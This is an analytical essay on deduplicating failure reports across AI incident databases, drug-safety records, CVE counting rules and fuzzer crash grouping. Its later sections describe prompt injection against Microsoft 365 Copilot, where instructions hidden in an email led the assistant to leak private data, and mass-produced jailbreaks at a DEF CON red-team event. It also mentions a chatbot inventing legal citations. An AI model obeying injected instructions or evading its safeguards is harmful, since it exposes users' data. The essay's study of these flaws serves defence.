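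A third model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and other details from three articles, each from a different outlet. To look for duplicates, AIM turns each summary into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the lists by *cosine similarity*. This calculation treats each list as an arrow in space. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the lengths of both arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96.

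AIM finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are closest to the new cluster's summary, and o3-mini judges whether the cluster belongs with any of them. If none fits, AIM creates a new entry.

Two texts can have high cosine similarity even if they describe different events. If a newspaper did cover Houston, the summary would be very close to the Chicago one, since both would describe a lawyer, a chatbot and invented cases. Only o3-mini's check would keep them apart, and the OECD describes that check loosely, as whether the events "can be clustered together". The limit of ten could cause the opposite error, because if AIM already contains a dozen similar stories, the one that matches may not be among the ten closest.

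#### The four-day window

AIM runs every day on clusters that are one to four days old. The OECD set a four-day limit on adding articles so that it would catch the peak of media coverage, but later articles are likely to become a separate event.

The comparison with existing entries should prevent this, because late clusters go through it too. It often doesn't, possibly because AIM writes the summary when it first adds an entry. If a judge fines the Chicago lawyer three months later, the new articles will be mostly about the judge and the fine, and the stored summary will mention neither. AIM's editors could reduce the problem by updating the summary as the story develops, or by storing facts that stay the same, such as the names of the parties and the filing date.

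The general method seems to have stayed the same since September 2025. In July 2026 OECD's *Event Registry data*, a note on the previous method, still gave November 2024 as the date the current method replaced it. But the OECD may have changed the models, because OpenAI released all three in 2024 or early 2025 and much better ones now exist. A better model could improve the final judgement considerably even if the four-day window stayed the same.

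The OECD's methodology gives no error rate for the grouping. The note on the previous method reports a precision of 89% and a recall of 90%, but these figures measure how well the old software recognised sentences about AI incidents, not whether it could tell that two clusters covered the same incident.

### How often the matching goes wrong

Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) match reports to incidents by hand. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested software that suggests which incident a report belongs to. The software compares embeddings by cosine similarity, as AIM does, and gives the editor a ranked list of incidents. They used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from October 2024, training their models on three quarters of the reports and testing them on 475 others.

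The best model put the right incident among its top three suggestions for 98.2% of the reports. Traditional keyword matching did so for 58.4%. The scores imply that the model ranked the right incident first about 95% of the time. If the AIID let the software attach reports without an editor, about one in twenty would be attached to the wrong incident.

Headlines alone were much less reliable, at 77.2% in the top three. For example, in one incident in the database, a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. One headline says 54 workers received treatment, while another says 24 went to hospital. Someone who read only the headlines might suspect two accidents, but the text of both articles mentions 54 workers.

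These results are encouraging for an editor who wants a shortlist, but the test was easier than an editor's job. Every test report belonged to an incident that was already in the list. An editor also has to recognise reports of new incidents, and the software always suggests a closest match. It would probably suggest the Chicago incident for the Houston order, and Russo and colleagues did not measure how often such a suggestion would cause a false merge. Accuracy also did not rise steadily when they added training reports in order of date. The correct incident was in the top three for 92.1% of test reports with 571 training reports, 88.3% with 1,713 and 95.3% with 2,855.

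The better evidence on both kinds of error comes from drug safety. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs VigiBase, has used a program called vigiMatch since 2014. The program uses a refined version of Fellegi and Sunter's approach. Two reports that share a rare drug get a higher score than two that share paracetamol. A mismatch in the side effects lowers the score less than a mismatch in the drugs, because people often record the same reaction under different terms. vigiMatch saves time by comparing only reports that have at least one drug and one broad class of side effect in common.

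Unlike Fellegi and Sunter's rule, vigiMatch has a single threshold. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre sets it by comparing the scores of confirmed duplicates with those of random pairs. The Centre's *Deduplication through vigiMatch* describes pairs scoring above the threshold as only suspected duplicates.

Barrett and colleagues, who work at the centre, compared the older version with a new one. The new version learns from known duplicates how much weight to give each kind of evidence, and has separate models for medicines and vaccines. It also extracts dates from the free text of a report. The researchers left out reports on COVID-19 vaccines because these were too numerous and unusual.

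They measured *precision*, the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates, by feeding random pairs to each model until it had flagged 100. For medicines, the new model had to process 20.5 billion pairs to reach that number. A doctor then examined the flagged pairs. They measured *recall*, the share of real duplicates that the software finds, on separate sets of known duplicates, most of them from regulators in the United States, Spain, the Netherlands and Britain.

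| Model | Precision | Recall across test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Older version, medicines | 41% | 24–53% |
| New version, medicines | 54% | 40–86% |
| New version, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

If the centre merged every flagged pair automatically, nearly half of the merges for medicines would be false, even with the new version. Many of the wrongly flagged pairs were related in some other way, but merging them would still distort a count. Low recall is expected from the older version because its threshold is the average score of known duplicates. If the scores are spread evenly around that average, it misses about half of the duplicates.

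With only 100 pairs per model, the gain from 41% to 54% could partly be luck. A second reader's labels agreed with the doctor's well beyond chance but far from perfectly (a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is complete agreement). The recall figures may be too high, because many of the known duplicates contain a reference number that points to the other report, and the new version uses that number. Barrett and colleagues also ran the test without the number, and the new medicines model still beat the old one on every set. But the recall tests used only duplicates that somebody had already found, and the others are probably harder to detect.

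Different events can also look almost identical. In a vaccination campaign, thousands of people of similar age receive the same vaccine in the same week, and many develop the same fever. The older version raised so many false alarms on vaccine reports that the centre stopped using it for them. Failures of a popular chatbot may look just as alike, because many people use the same product and experience much the same harm.

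The worst errors appeared when Barrett and colleagues ran both versions on every possible pair of reports from two African countries. The older version measured the rarity of a drug or side effect by its worldwide frequency, so it counted a shared detail as strong evidence of a match even if the detail was common in those countries but rare worldwide. Removing the duplicates it flagged would have cut the larger set from 19,042 reports to 13,363. The doctor checked 15 of the flagged pairs from each country and found no real duplicates. The new version, which uses each country's own frequencies, would have removed only 286 reports from the larger set, and 6 of the 15 pairs checked from that set were real duplicates.

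## When two software vulnerabilities are one: the CVE rules

Crash reports and drug reports describe events that happened at a particular time, which helps an editor match them. A software vulnerability can exist for years before anyone exploits it, so the people who maintain the CVE list can't use dates and places to tell two vulnerabilities apart. They need a rule about the flaws themselves, and their current rule is quite different from their original one.

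### Splitting by type and version

MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE list, published *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* in 2005. It gives four rules for deciding whether to "split" two flaws in the same software, which means giving them separate identifiers, or "merge" them under one.

1. If the flaws are different types of bug, split.
2. If they are the same type but one appears in a version of the software that the other does not, split.
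3. If they are the same type and affect the same versions, merge.
4. Do not split just because several products contain the same code.

The third rule could group many flaws under one identifier. CVE-2004-0737 covers one type of flaw in eleven inputs to the search page of Php-Nuke, a web publishing program. Three commands in IBM's DB2 database each had the same two types of flaw, and those six flaws share two identifiers, one for each type.

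MITRE works through an invented example of five bugs in one program. Some are buffer overflows, and the others are SQL injections, in which an attacker puts database commands into an input and the program runs them.

| Bug | Type | Version | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Buffer overflow | 1.0 | X |
| V2 | Buffer overflow | 1.0 | Y |
| V3 | SQL injection | 1.0 | X |
| V4 | SQL injection | 2.0 | Y |
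| V5 | Buffer overflow | 2.0 | Z |

An analyst could reasonably give these bugs anything from one to five identifiers:

| Rule | Groups | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| One per public report, if a single report covers them all | V1–V5 | 1 |
| By type | V1, V2, V5 / V3, V4 | 2 |
| By version | V1, V2, V3 / V4, V5 | 2 |
| By input | V1, V3 / V2, V4 / V5 | 3 |
| By type and version (MITRE's rules) | V1, V2 / V3 / V4 / V5 | 4 |
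| One per bug | V1 / V2 / V3 / V4 / V5 | 5 |

MITRE's page lists the second group under "by type" as V2 and V3, which must be a mistake, since V2 is a buffer overflow. Two of the rules give the same total but group the bugs differently, so two databases can list the same number of vulnerabilities for a program without listing the same vulnerabilities.

MITRE admits that its rules sometimes depart from "natural" logic, but defends them on the grounds that different analysts can apply them consistently. It doesn't argue that four is the true number.

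MITRE had tried counting every vulnerability separately in the CVE list. Christey (2013), who worked on the list at MITRE, explains in *CVE abstraction choices and the Linux kernel* that this failed in the first couple of years because reports often had too little detail to show how many vulnerabilities there were. More detail might arrive two weeks later and change the number. People also used the list for different purposes. A system administrator who installs one update may not care how many bugs it fixes, while the programmers who maintain versions of Linux wanted an identifier for each bug. Christey describes the way CVE counts vulnerabilities as a compromise that is rarely perfect for either group but lets them coordinate.

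In the dispute behind Christey's message, the number of identifiers could vary widely. A researcher had reported about 20 places where the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, could leak information, and all of them had received a single identifier. Some Linux maintainers objected. Christey raised the possibility of splitting the leaks by the part of the kernel they were in, which would give about 11 identifiers. He also noted that an "information leak" is a consequence of a bug, not a type of bug, so the type rule would probably have split the group anyway if someone had looked more closely.

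### Why repair replaced bug type

HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016) proposed to stop counting vulnerabilities by type. HSSEDI, a research institute working for the US Department of Homeland Security, wanted to issue identifiers faster because researchers were disclosing more vulnerabilities every year.

Its main criticism was that people in security had never agreed on what a type is. They could sort flaws by cause, impact or method of attack, and finding the precise type took extensive research. The meaning of "buffer overflow" had also changed. When MITRE wrote its early rules, putting many overflows under one identifier seemed natural, because the programmer had made a single conceptual mistake by not expecting input that was too long. By 2016, an analyst might see an overflow as one flaw in a chain, or as the final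 effect of an unrelated coding error.

HSSEDI suggested asking instead whether each flaw could be fixed without fixing the others. Flaws that pass this test are *independently fixable*, and each gets its own identifier. Under MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, as they stood in January 2018, two flaws are independently fixable if the supplier could fix one without the other, even if it repairs both in the same update.

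The new test suits the list's purpose, since most people who look up a vulnerability want to know whether they have something to repair. HSSEDI expected the test to cut processing time by about 10% but produce records with less technical detail.

The test may not be easier to apply. Christey had defended using type and version partly because a disclosure usually includes both early on and they seldom change. But to tell whether one fix would be enough, an analyst needs to know how the code is written. In MITRE's example, V1 and V2 are overflows in the same version through different inputs, and that description doesn't show whether they share faulty code. If the program copies each input with separate code, a programmer could fix either overflow alone, so they are two vulnerabilities. If both inputs pass through one faulty copying routine, the natural fix repairs both, so they are one.

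According to HSSEDI, the CVE team at MITRE had a rule of thumb that analysts should spend five minutes looking for each missing piece of information. Many decisions were therefore likely to end in "not clear", which made the instructions for unclear cases very important.

### The rules since August 2026

Version 4.2.0 of the rules took effect on 25 August 2026. The CVE Program leaves most decisions to *CVE Numbering Authorities*, organisations permitted to assign identifiers. Many of them make the affected software. The basic test is that different, independently fixable vulnerabilities should get different identifiers. The rules distinguish "should" from "must", so this test is a recommendation rather than a requirement. The CVE Program also leaves the interpretation of "independently fixable" to the authority's judgement.

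*Interdependent flaws* count as one vulnerability. Suppose a program multiplies an image's width by its height to work out how much memory it needs. If the image is huge, the result is too large to store and wraps round to a small number (an integer overflow). The program then sets aside too little memory and writes past the end of it (a buffer overflow). If the buffer overflow occurs only when the integer overflow does, the authority should treat them as one vulnerability, and correcting the arithmetic would remove both. Under the 2005 rules, an analyst would have split them because they are different types of bug.

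*Shared code* also leads to a single identifier. If a browser and a photo editor both contain the same faulty library for opening images, the authority must not assign more than one identifier. Installing a corrected copy of the library does not create a new vulnerability in either product. Products with similar flaws in separately written code should get separate identifiers. MITRE noted in 2005 that more than 20 FTP servers, which are programs for transferring files, had a buffer overflow triggered by an overly long user name. If their makers wrote the code independently, these count as more than 20 vulnerabilities, even though the programmers all made the same mistake.

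*Shared specifications* are harder, because many products may become vulnerable by following the same protocol or calling the same ready-made function. If there is a secure way to use the protocol or function, each known vulnerable product must have its own identifier; otherwise, they must all share one. HSSEDI's example is strcpy, a function in the C programming language that copies text without checking that it fits. Programmers are supposed to check the length first, so every program that omits the check has its own vulnerability. An analyst who thought strcpy impossible to use safely would instead assign one identifier to all those programs, so a disagreement about what programmers can reasonably manage could change the count from one to hundreds.

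The rules give no firm answer for *incomplete fixes*. In another of MITRE's 2005 examples, an attacker can read private files by putting "../", which means "go up one folder", into a file name. The next version blocks this, but an attacker can still get through with "....//". This can happen if the program deletes "../" from the middle of the longer string, because the remaining characters spell "../" again. Under MITRE's version rule, these counted as two vulnerabilities. Today an authority may assign a new identifier to the remaining insecurity or keep using the old one, so two authorities could handle identical cases differently while both following the rules.

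An authority can also merge or split identifiers after publication. If it merges them, it must reject the redundant ones and explain why. In choosing which to keep, it should consider which came first and how widely people use each. If it splits an identifier, it publishes new records for the separate parts.

Changes to the rules don't apply to identifiers that already exist. Eleven Php-Nuke inputs still share one entry, though a numbering authority might assign several today. The list therefore mixes entries counted under different rules, and part of any change in the yearly total may come from the rule changes.

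### Opposite defaults

An authority that cannot tell whether two flaws can be fixed independently should assign one identifier. It should assign several if it cannot tell whether two products share the vulnerable code, or whether a specification has a secure use. These defaults look inconsistent, since the authority is equally uncertain in each case.

All of them appear in HSSEDI's 2016 proposal. Until then, according to HSSEDI, analysts gave each reported vulnerability its own identifier when type, version and shared code did not settle whether to merge them. The change to a single identifier for doubtful flaws reversed that practice, but HSSEDI never discusses the harm a wrong merge could do. It did assess the consequences for shared code, estimating that analysts would miss about six relationships between products each year and save up to 2% of processing time. Some users would deal with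 the same vulnerability twice, and others would not learn that their own product contained the faulty code. HSSEDI considered that risk low.

Opposite defaults can both be right if mistakes do different amounts of harm in the two situations. Let *p* be the chance that two reported flaws are really one, *M* the harm from a false merge and *S* the harm from a false split. Assigning one identifier has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*M*, and assigning two has an expected harm of *pS*. One identifier is therefore better when *p* is greater than *M*/(*M* + *S*).

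Within one product, a false merge often does little harm. The supplier may well repair both flaws in one update, and a customer who installs it is safe from both. If a false split does twice as much harm as a false merge, because people investigate the same problem twice, the authority should merge whenever *p* exceeds one third. Between products, a false merge could do much more harm. If one supplier announces a fix, customers of the other may see the same identifier and assume the fix covers them too. If that mistake does four times as much harm as a false split, the authority should merge only when *p* exceeds 80%. With these invented ratios, an analyst who puts *p* at 50% should merge within one product and split between products, as the rules recommend.

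The default for products seems sound, because different suppliers usually release their fixes at different times. The default for flaws within one product is weaker. If the supplier repairs one flaw in March and the other in June, customers may see in March that the vulnerability has a fix and stop worrying. But once there are separate fixes, it is clear that the flaws can be fixed independently, and the authority can split the identifier. A wrong merge is also easier to undo than a wrong split, because splitting keeps the old identifier and adds a new one. Undoing a wrong split means rejecting an identifier that people may already have in their records.

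One default makes the total number of vulnerabilities too low and the other makes it too high, so nobody can safely treat the total as a minimum or a maximum.

### Testing the repair rule on crashes

Software testers face the same question on a much larger scale. A *fuzzer* feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and saves the ones that make it crash. Thousands of those inputs may trigger the same bug, and testers usually group them by a quick method because they don't have time to work out a repair for each.

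One quick method looks at which parts of the program ran before the crash. AFL, a popular fuzzer, calls a crash "unique" if the program took a step it had not taken in any earlier crash, or skipped one it had taken in all of them. Another method uses the *call stack*, the list of functions the program was in the middle of running when it crashed. The software turns the last few functions on the list, often three to five, into a short code called a *stack hash*, and treats crashes with the same hash as the same bug.

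*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees and colleagues, 2018) compares both methods with a definition based on repair, under which two crashing inputs show the same bug if a single, suitably minimal fix stops both from crashing the program. The researchers collected 57,142 crashing inputs for cxxfilt, a small programming tool whose developers had since fixed most of its bugs. They built 812 successive versions of the tool and ran every input on every version to see which change stopped each crash.

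Nine fixes accounted for nearly all the inputs. AFL's method counted 57,044 "unique" crashes for those nine bugs, more than 6,000 times too many. Stack hashing gave 595 hashes, about 66 times too many. One bug produced 362 different hashes.

Stack hashing also made false merges, as about 16% of the hashes appeared with more than one bug. Only two inputs triggered the rarest bug, and both had hashes that also belonged to other bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per hash could have discarded both and missed the bug. A method can therefore greatly overcount bugs and still lose some of them.

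The choice of unit even affected whether one fuzzer seemed better than another. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, found significantly more "unique" crashes than AFL (*p* = 10⁻¹⁰). When Klees and colleagues counted bugs instead, AFLFast's lead was slight and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.066).

The count of nine depends partly on judgement. The researchers inspected each change to see whether it fixed one bug or several, and divided one large batch of changes into five fixes. They also set aside four inputs that stopped crashing for no reason they could find. None of these choices could explain the gap between nine and 57,044, but the study covers a single program, and the ratios may be very different for other programs.

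Later, *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of grouping crashes, using more than 300,000 crashes caused by 50 known bugs in 14 programs. The paper's own method, also called GPTrace, uses a language model to turn the technical details of each crash into an embedding, then groups crashes whose embeddings are close together. Crashwalk uses stack hashes. DeFault looks for code that tends to run in crashes, and Igor compares simplified maps of the path each crash took through the program.

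The researchers scored each method on *purity* and *inverse purity*. Purity is the share of crashes that belong to the most common bug in their group, so false merges lower it. Inverse purity is the share of crashes that fall in the largest group for their bug, so false splits lower it. The table gives the average scores across the programs and the total number of groups each method made for the 50 bugs.

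| Method | Groups | Purity | Inverse purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | 75 | 98% | 94% |
| Crashwalk | 1,213 | 98% | 69% |
| DeFault | 28 | 82% | 97% |
| Igor | 40 | 78% | 83% |

Crashwalk split far too much. Most of its groups came from one program, where it made 825 groups for eight bugs. Igor's total of 40 was the closest to the true figure of 50, but its purity was the lowest of the four. Its false merges and false splits partly cancelled out, so the total makes its sorting look more accurate than it was.

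GPTrace was the only method to score above 90% on both measures, but a method can have a purity of 98% and still miss bugs. Purity counts crashes, so a bug with two crashes among thousands hardly affects it. The benchmark's labels also needed correction. There were originally 61, each supposedly for a different bug, but researchers found that some shared a root cause. Herter and colleagues removed the duplicates and a few bugs whose crashes they could not reproduce, which left 50.

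Researchers still use the quick methods, mainly because they don't require anyone to fix any bugs. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of how well language models find bugs, counts crashes by the kind of fault and up to three function names. It uses this measure because it is stable, and accepts that a model may score twice for reaching the same bug in two ways. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers that test the software inside devices, documents errors in both directions. In one example, a single bug produces two different call stacks because an interrupt arrives slightly later the second time. In another, two bugs corrupt the same variable, and a quick method can mistake them for one.

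### When one patch repairs three bugs

Repair is much better than these shortcuts, but the result depends on which patch somebody writes. A patch that removes an entire feature "fixes" every bug in it, so they would all count as one. A patch that blocks only one exact input would make every crashing input a separate bug. To exclude such patches, Klees and colleagues require the fix to be minimal, and they expect it to work for other inputs of the same kind. But judging whether a patch is minimal already takes some idea of what one bug is, so the test has a little of the circularity that Quine found in Davidson's account of events.

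This problem came up in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which AI systems find and repair flaws that the organisers have planted in real software. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a system that used repair to sort crashes during the contest. When a new crash arrived, the system reran it on software it had already patched. If the crash no longer happened, it was treated as a duplicate.

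In one program, the organisers had planted three bugs in the code that recognises the words "true", "false" and "null". In each case the code could read past the end of the text because it checked for too few remaining characters. PatchIsland received a crash involving "true" and wrote a patch that corrected all three checks, so it treated the three bugs as one. They would also count as one under the 2005 CVE rules, because they are of the same type and in the same version. Under the current rules they would probably count as three, because a programmer could correct any one of the checks without changing the others. PatchIsland's developers concluded that deciding when vulnerabilities are equivalent is "extremely subjective".

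They also worried about what they call a "superman patch", a complex patch that repairs several unrelated problems at once and makes them look like one. Other patches can make a crash disappear without anyone having found its cause. One of PatchIsland's stopped a crash by catching the error message but left the fault in the code. Of its 14 patches for flaws that the organisers had not planted, 10 stopped the crash without properly repairing the flaw. This did little damage to the sorting, because all three duplicates that faulty patches removed were real duplicates.

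The repair rule works best when someone who understands the code has already written a good, narrow fix. The nine bugs in cxxfilt met that condition because years of maintenance had produced the fixes. A numbering authority often has to decide before any fix exists, so it must imagine what one would look like.

### Who decides, and who gets the credit

The people who make these judgements often have a stake in the answer. The CVE Program gives the authority with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, the first chance to assign an identifier. If a vulnerability is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether the vulnerability exists and, if so, find someone else to assign the identifier. Anyone can dispute the result. But a supplier that does assign identifiers normally decides how many there will be.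 If it wants a short list of vulnerabilities, it can say it wasn't sure whether two flaws could be fixed independently, and the default in that case is a single identifier.

Researchers have the opposite incentive, because identifiers bring them credit. *Confusing Value with Enumeration* (Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) examined 304 papers from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024 that claimed new CVE identifiers. The papers claimed 1,803 identifiers in total, 38% of them in fuzzing papers. Schloegel and colleagues tried to find out how the software's maintainers had responded to each one.

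The maintainers had fixed or confirmed the problem for 1,189 identifiers, or 66%. The other 34% include 274 whose details were not yet public and 101 in software that nobody seemed to maintain any more. In 52 cases, the maintainers explicitly disputed that there was a bug or that it affected security. Authorities that assign identifiers for other people's software assigned 49 of those 52, probably because they often don't know the code well enough to check a report.

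Schloegel and colleagues also found several identifiers for what was essentially one bug. Sometimes a single code change had fixed the crashes from two inputs with separate identifiers. In other cases, identical code appeared twice a few lines apart, and each copy had its own identifier. The second kind is debatable, since a programmer could fix either copy alone. The researchers counted such identifiers as fixed unless the maintainers objected, so their figures show how often maintainers accepted a vulnerability but not how many of the 1,803 were false splits.

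Their survey of 103 academic authors and reviewers shows why someone might want extra identifiers. About 71% said they try to get identifiers for the vulnerabilities they discover, and 68% said identifiers improve their impression of a paper. More than half wrongly believed that somebody always verifies a vulnerability before it gets an identifier. Yet 67% said identifiers should not affect whether a conference accepts a paper. In a small experiment within the survey, some respondents read an abstract that mentioned "several CVEs" and others read one that mentioned "several vulnerabilities". Both groups rated the work's real-world impact similarly, so the advantage of having identifiers may be smaller than authors suppose.

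The evidence about suppliers is weaker. Some respondents said that companies are reluctant to issue identifiers because they want to protect their reputations, and one described a company that refused because it would not or could not fix the bug. These individual accounts concern refusing identifiers altogether. They make it plausible that suppliers also merge flaws to reduce the number of identifiers, but don't establish it.

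The AI Cyber Challenge gave researchers a reason to treat related bugs as one. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a technical report on one of the competing systems, teams lost points for submitting several patches for the same root cause. A team that found the faulty checks for "true", "false" and "null", and wasn't sure whether they had one root cause or three, could avoid risking a penalty by submitting one patch for all of them. A researcher who found the same checks while writing a conference paper would have reason to ask for three identifiers.

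## Can an AI model's failures be told apart by their repair?

A developer who counts an AI model's failures mostly wants to know what to fix, which is a reason to count them by their repairs. The first premise of this argument is that two failures are the same if a single repair removes both, and different if a developer could repair either one alone. The second is that a model's failures have identifiable repairs. If both are true, developers could count a model's failures the way the CVE list counts vulnerabilities.

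Telling failures apart by their repair works fairly well for ordinary software, as long as the repair is minimal. But it assumes that the repair can be identified, which is much more doubtful for AI. A programmer can usually find the few lines of code that cause a crash. A language model's answers depend on billions of numbers, called *weights*, which training adjusts together, and developers usually can't point to the ones that produce made-up court cases. Instead, they train the model further or put something around it, such as a filter.

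### Repairs that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose the developer of the Chicago and Houston lawyers' chatbot measures how often it makes each of three kinds of mistake, then tries two changes. The figures are invented.

| Version | Invents a case | Misquotes a real case | Refuses a proper request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 8% | 1% |
| After retraining | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| With a filter that looks up case names | 1% | 8% | 1% |

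Retraining greatly reduces both invented cases and misquotations, which suggests that they are one failure. But the filter stops most invented cases and no misquotations, which suggests that they are two.

For a program, the minimal repair would settle whether two failures are the same, but here it is unclear which repair is minimal. The filter has fewer side effects, but the model still invents cases, and the filter only stops them from reaching the lawyer. In the vocabulary of faults, errors and failures, it prevents the failure and leaves the error. Retraining may come closer to repairing the fault, but it also makes the chatbot refuse six times as many proper requests.

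A developer can also make a filter as narrow as they like. If a filter blocked only one wording of a request, every wording would count as a separate flaw, and there are endless ways to ask for a precedent. Klees and colleagues' answer is that a fix should work for other inputs of the same kind, but this is harder to apply to a chatbot. In a program, inputs are of the same kind if they reach the same faulty code. Every request to a chatbot runs through the same weights, so somebody has to decide how similar two requests must be to count as the same kind.

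At the other extreme, replacing the whole model may remove hundreds of failures in a day, but nobody would conclude that they were all the same failure.

### Random outputs and silent updates

Testers can check a repair to a program by running it again on the input that made it crash. But a chatbot's output is partly random, so a request that produced a false citation yesterday may produce a correct one today even if nobody has changed anything.

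If a failure happens with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing none in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that happens 1% of the time, a developer who repairs nothing still has a 37% chance of 100 clean attempts. It takes 299 clean attempts to bring that chance below 5%. To show that one repair removed two failures, the developer has to run such a test for each failure.

Many repairs only make a failure rarer, so the developer also needs a threshold for calling it fixed. If the threshold in the example is 2.5%, retraining fixes the invented cases but not the misquotations, and they look like two failures, whereas at 4% it fixes both and they look like one. Meeting the same threshold is a poor reason for thinking that two failures are the same, even if the threshold is sensible for deciding whether to release the chatbot.

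Updates make this harder when a model runs only on its developer's computers. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that users often can't see which version they have, and that a flaw may be impossible to reproduce once the developer has fixed it. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most forms for reporting flaws ask only for the model's name. The Chicago and Houston lawyers used the same chatbot a month apart, but it may have been running different weights each time. If it no longer invents cases when somebody investigates, the reason could be a deliberate repair, a side effect of an update or luck.

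### Which AI flaws get CVE identifiers

Since 2024, authorities that assign CVE identifiers have not been allowed to accept or refuse a flaw solely because of the type of technology it affects. CVE Program staff said when they announced the change that nothing, including AI, is automatically excluded.

There were very few such entries before then. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) mentions only one known entry about a flaw in a machine-learning model as of September 2022, for an email spam filter. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues put the total at two. That figure must exclude flaws in products built around a model, because the list has had several of those since 2025.

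One of them, CVE-2025-32711, concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. It involves *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read and the model follows them. *CVE-2025-32711*, a page from the security company Intruder, quotes a post that describes the material as an email the assistant could retrieve even if nobody had opened it. The flaw let an outsider obtain private information, and Microsoft has since addressed it.

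The record helps people confirm that they are discussing the same problem, but it gives outsiders little help in judging whether two failures are the same. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) marks Copilot as an "exclusively hosted service" and lists no range of affected versions. Customers can't run the versions from before and after the repair, or find out whether Microsoft changed the model, a filter or the assistant's access to data. GCVE also has an October 2025 record for Word Copilot, with the same title, a similar description and its own identifier. The two products should have shared an identifier if they shared the vulnerable code, but the published descriptions don't establish whether the code was shared.

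A prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for developing software, is easier to examine because a researcher could in principle install versions from before and after the repair and compare them. The record at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, lists affected versions, such as those from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5.

These three records also show why sorting by type would not be a good alternative. GCVE currently classes the first Copilot flaw as a general injection weakness, CWE-74. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, puts it in the narrower class of command injection, CWE-77, which is also the class of the Word Copilot flaw. The GitLab flaw is classed as CWE-1427, which was made for language-model prompts, but the guidance in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* warns that this class may be wrong when the instructions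 arrive in material from a third party. A change of class could have changed the number of identifiers under MITRE's original rules, but it doesn't have to under the repair rule.

#### Filters that someone can always get round

Under a CVE Program rule, getting past an inherently imperfect detector should not normally count as a vulnerability. For example, a virus scanner doesn't need a new CVE identifier for each virus it misses. By the same reasoning, if endless wordings can slip past a chatbot's filter, each new one would not count as a separate failure.

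The rule has exceptions for fundamentally ineffective detectors and for specific flaws in a detector's implementation. A filter that a developer forgot to switch on for Spanish would probably qualify, and would count as one vulnerability no matter how many Spanish requests got through. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model's own training to refuse harmful requests. That training partly acts as a detector, but its effects are spread through the same weights as everything else the model does.

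#### One identifier for every product, or one for each

The rule for shared specifications, under which the number of identifiers depends on whether a secure use exists, could have much larger effects.

CIRCL's *CWE-1427* says that a language model often has no way to tell which instructions in a prompt are malicious. If that means no product can safely let a model read an untrusted email, all prompt injections of this kind should share one identifier. But a developer can also make an assistant safer by limiting what it may do after reading the email. If those limits make it secure enough, each product without them has its own vulnerability, and there could be hundreds of identifiers. When an authority can't tell which case applies, it assigns separate identifiers by default, and the Copilot and GitLab flaws do have separate ones. So far, then, authorities have treated secure use as possible,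 or at least have not ruled it out.

Many companies build products on the same base model, and if weights count as code, a flaw in those weights should have one identifier. This makes sense when one developer runs the model for everybody and can repair it centrally, but less sense when companies have downloaded the weights and trained them further, because the original flaw may then need dozens of separate repairs. A company that replaces its modified weights with a corrected original has to repeat its own training.

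#### Leaving the model out of it

The CVE Program may avoid some of these questions by concentrating on the software around models. Its AI working group drafted a guide in 2025 on when flaws in AI products should get identifiers. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The chipmaker NVIDIA takes a similar position, with one possible exception for models deliberately corrupted during training, because people can track the poisoned weights as a distinct item.

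This boundary is sensible for a security list because an application has code, permissions and release dates, to which the repair rule can be applied. But it leaves out the Chicago and Houston filings, along with most of what goes wrong when ordinary people use chatbots. Under the rules, an authority that is unsure about a case should lean towards assigning an identifier so that people can discuss the issue.

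Someone who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) reviewed the policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 64% had a channel for disclosing vulnerabilities, and only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. A low number of identifiers is therefore a poor measure of how many flaws there are.

### Reports of flaws rather than vulnerabilities

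Some researchers have tried to build a reporting system for the failures that security lists leave out. In an early test in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' paper, defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's intended design and scope. Participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400.

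The reviewers soon had to decide what counted as one flaw. Language models sometimes fail, so a single bad answer might reflect only the known failure rate. The reviewers offered $500 for evidence of a systematic failure and $50 for an interesting single example. Participants then found they could mass-produce *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. By the end of the first day, the reviewers had stopped paying for single jailbreaks. The number of reports from that event therefore partly reflects what the reviewers were paying for.

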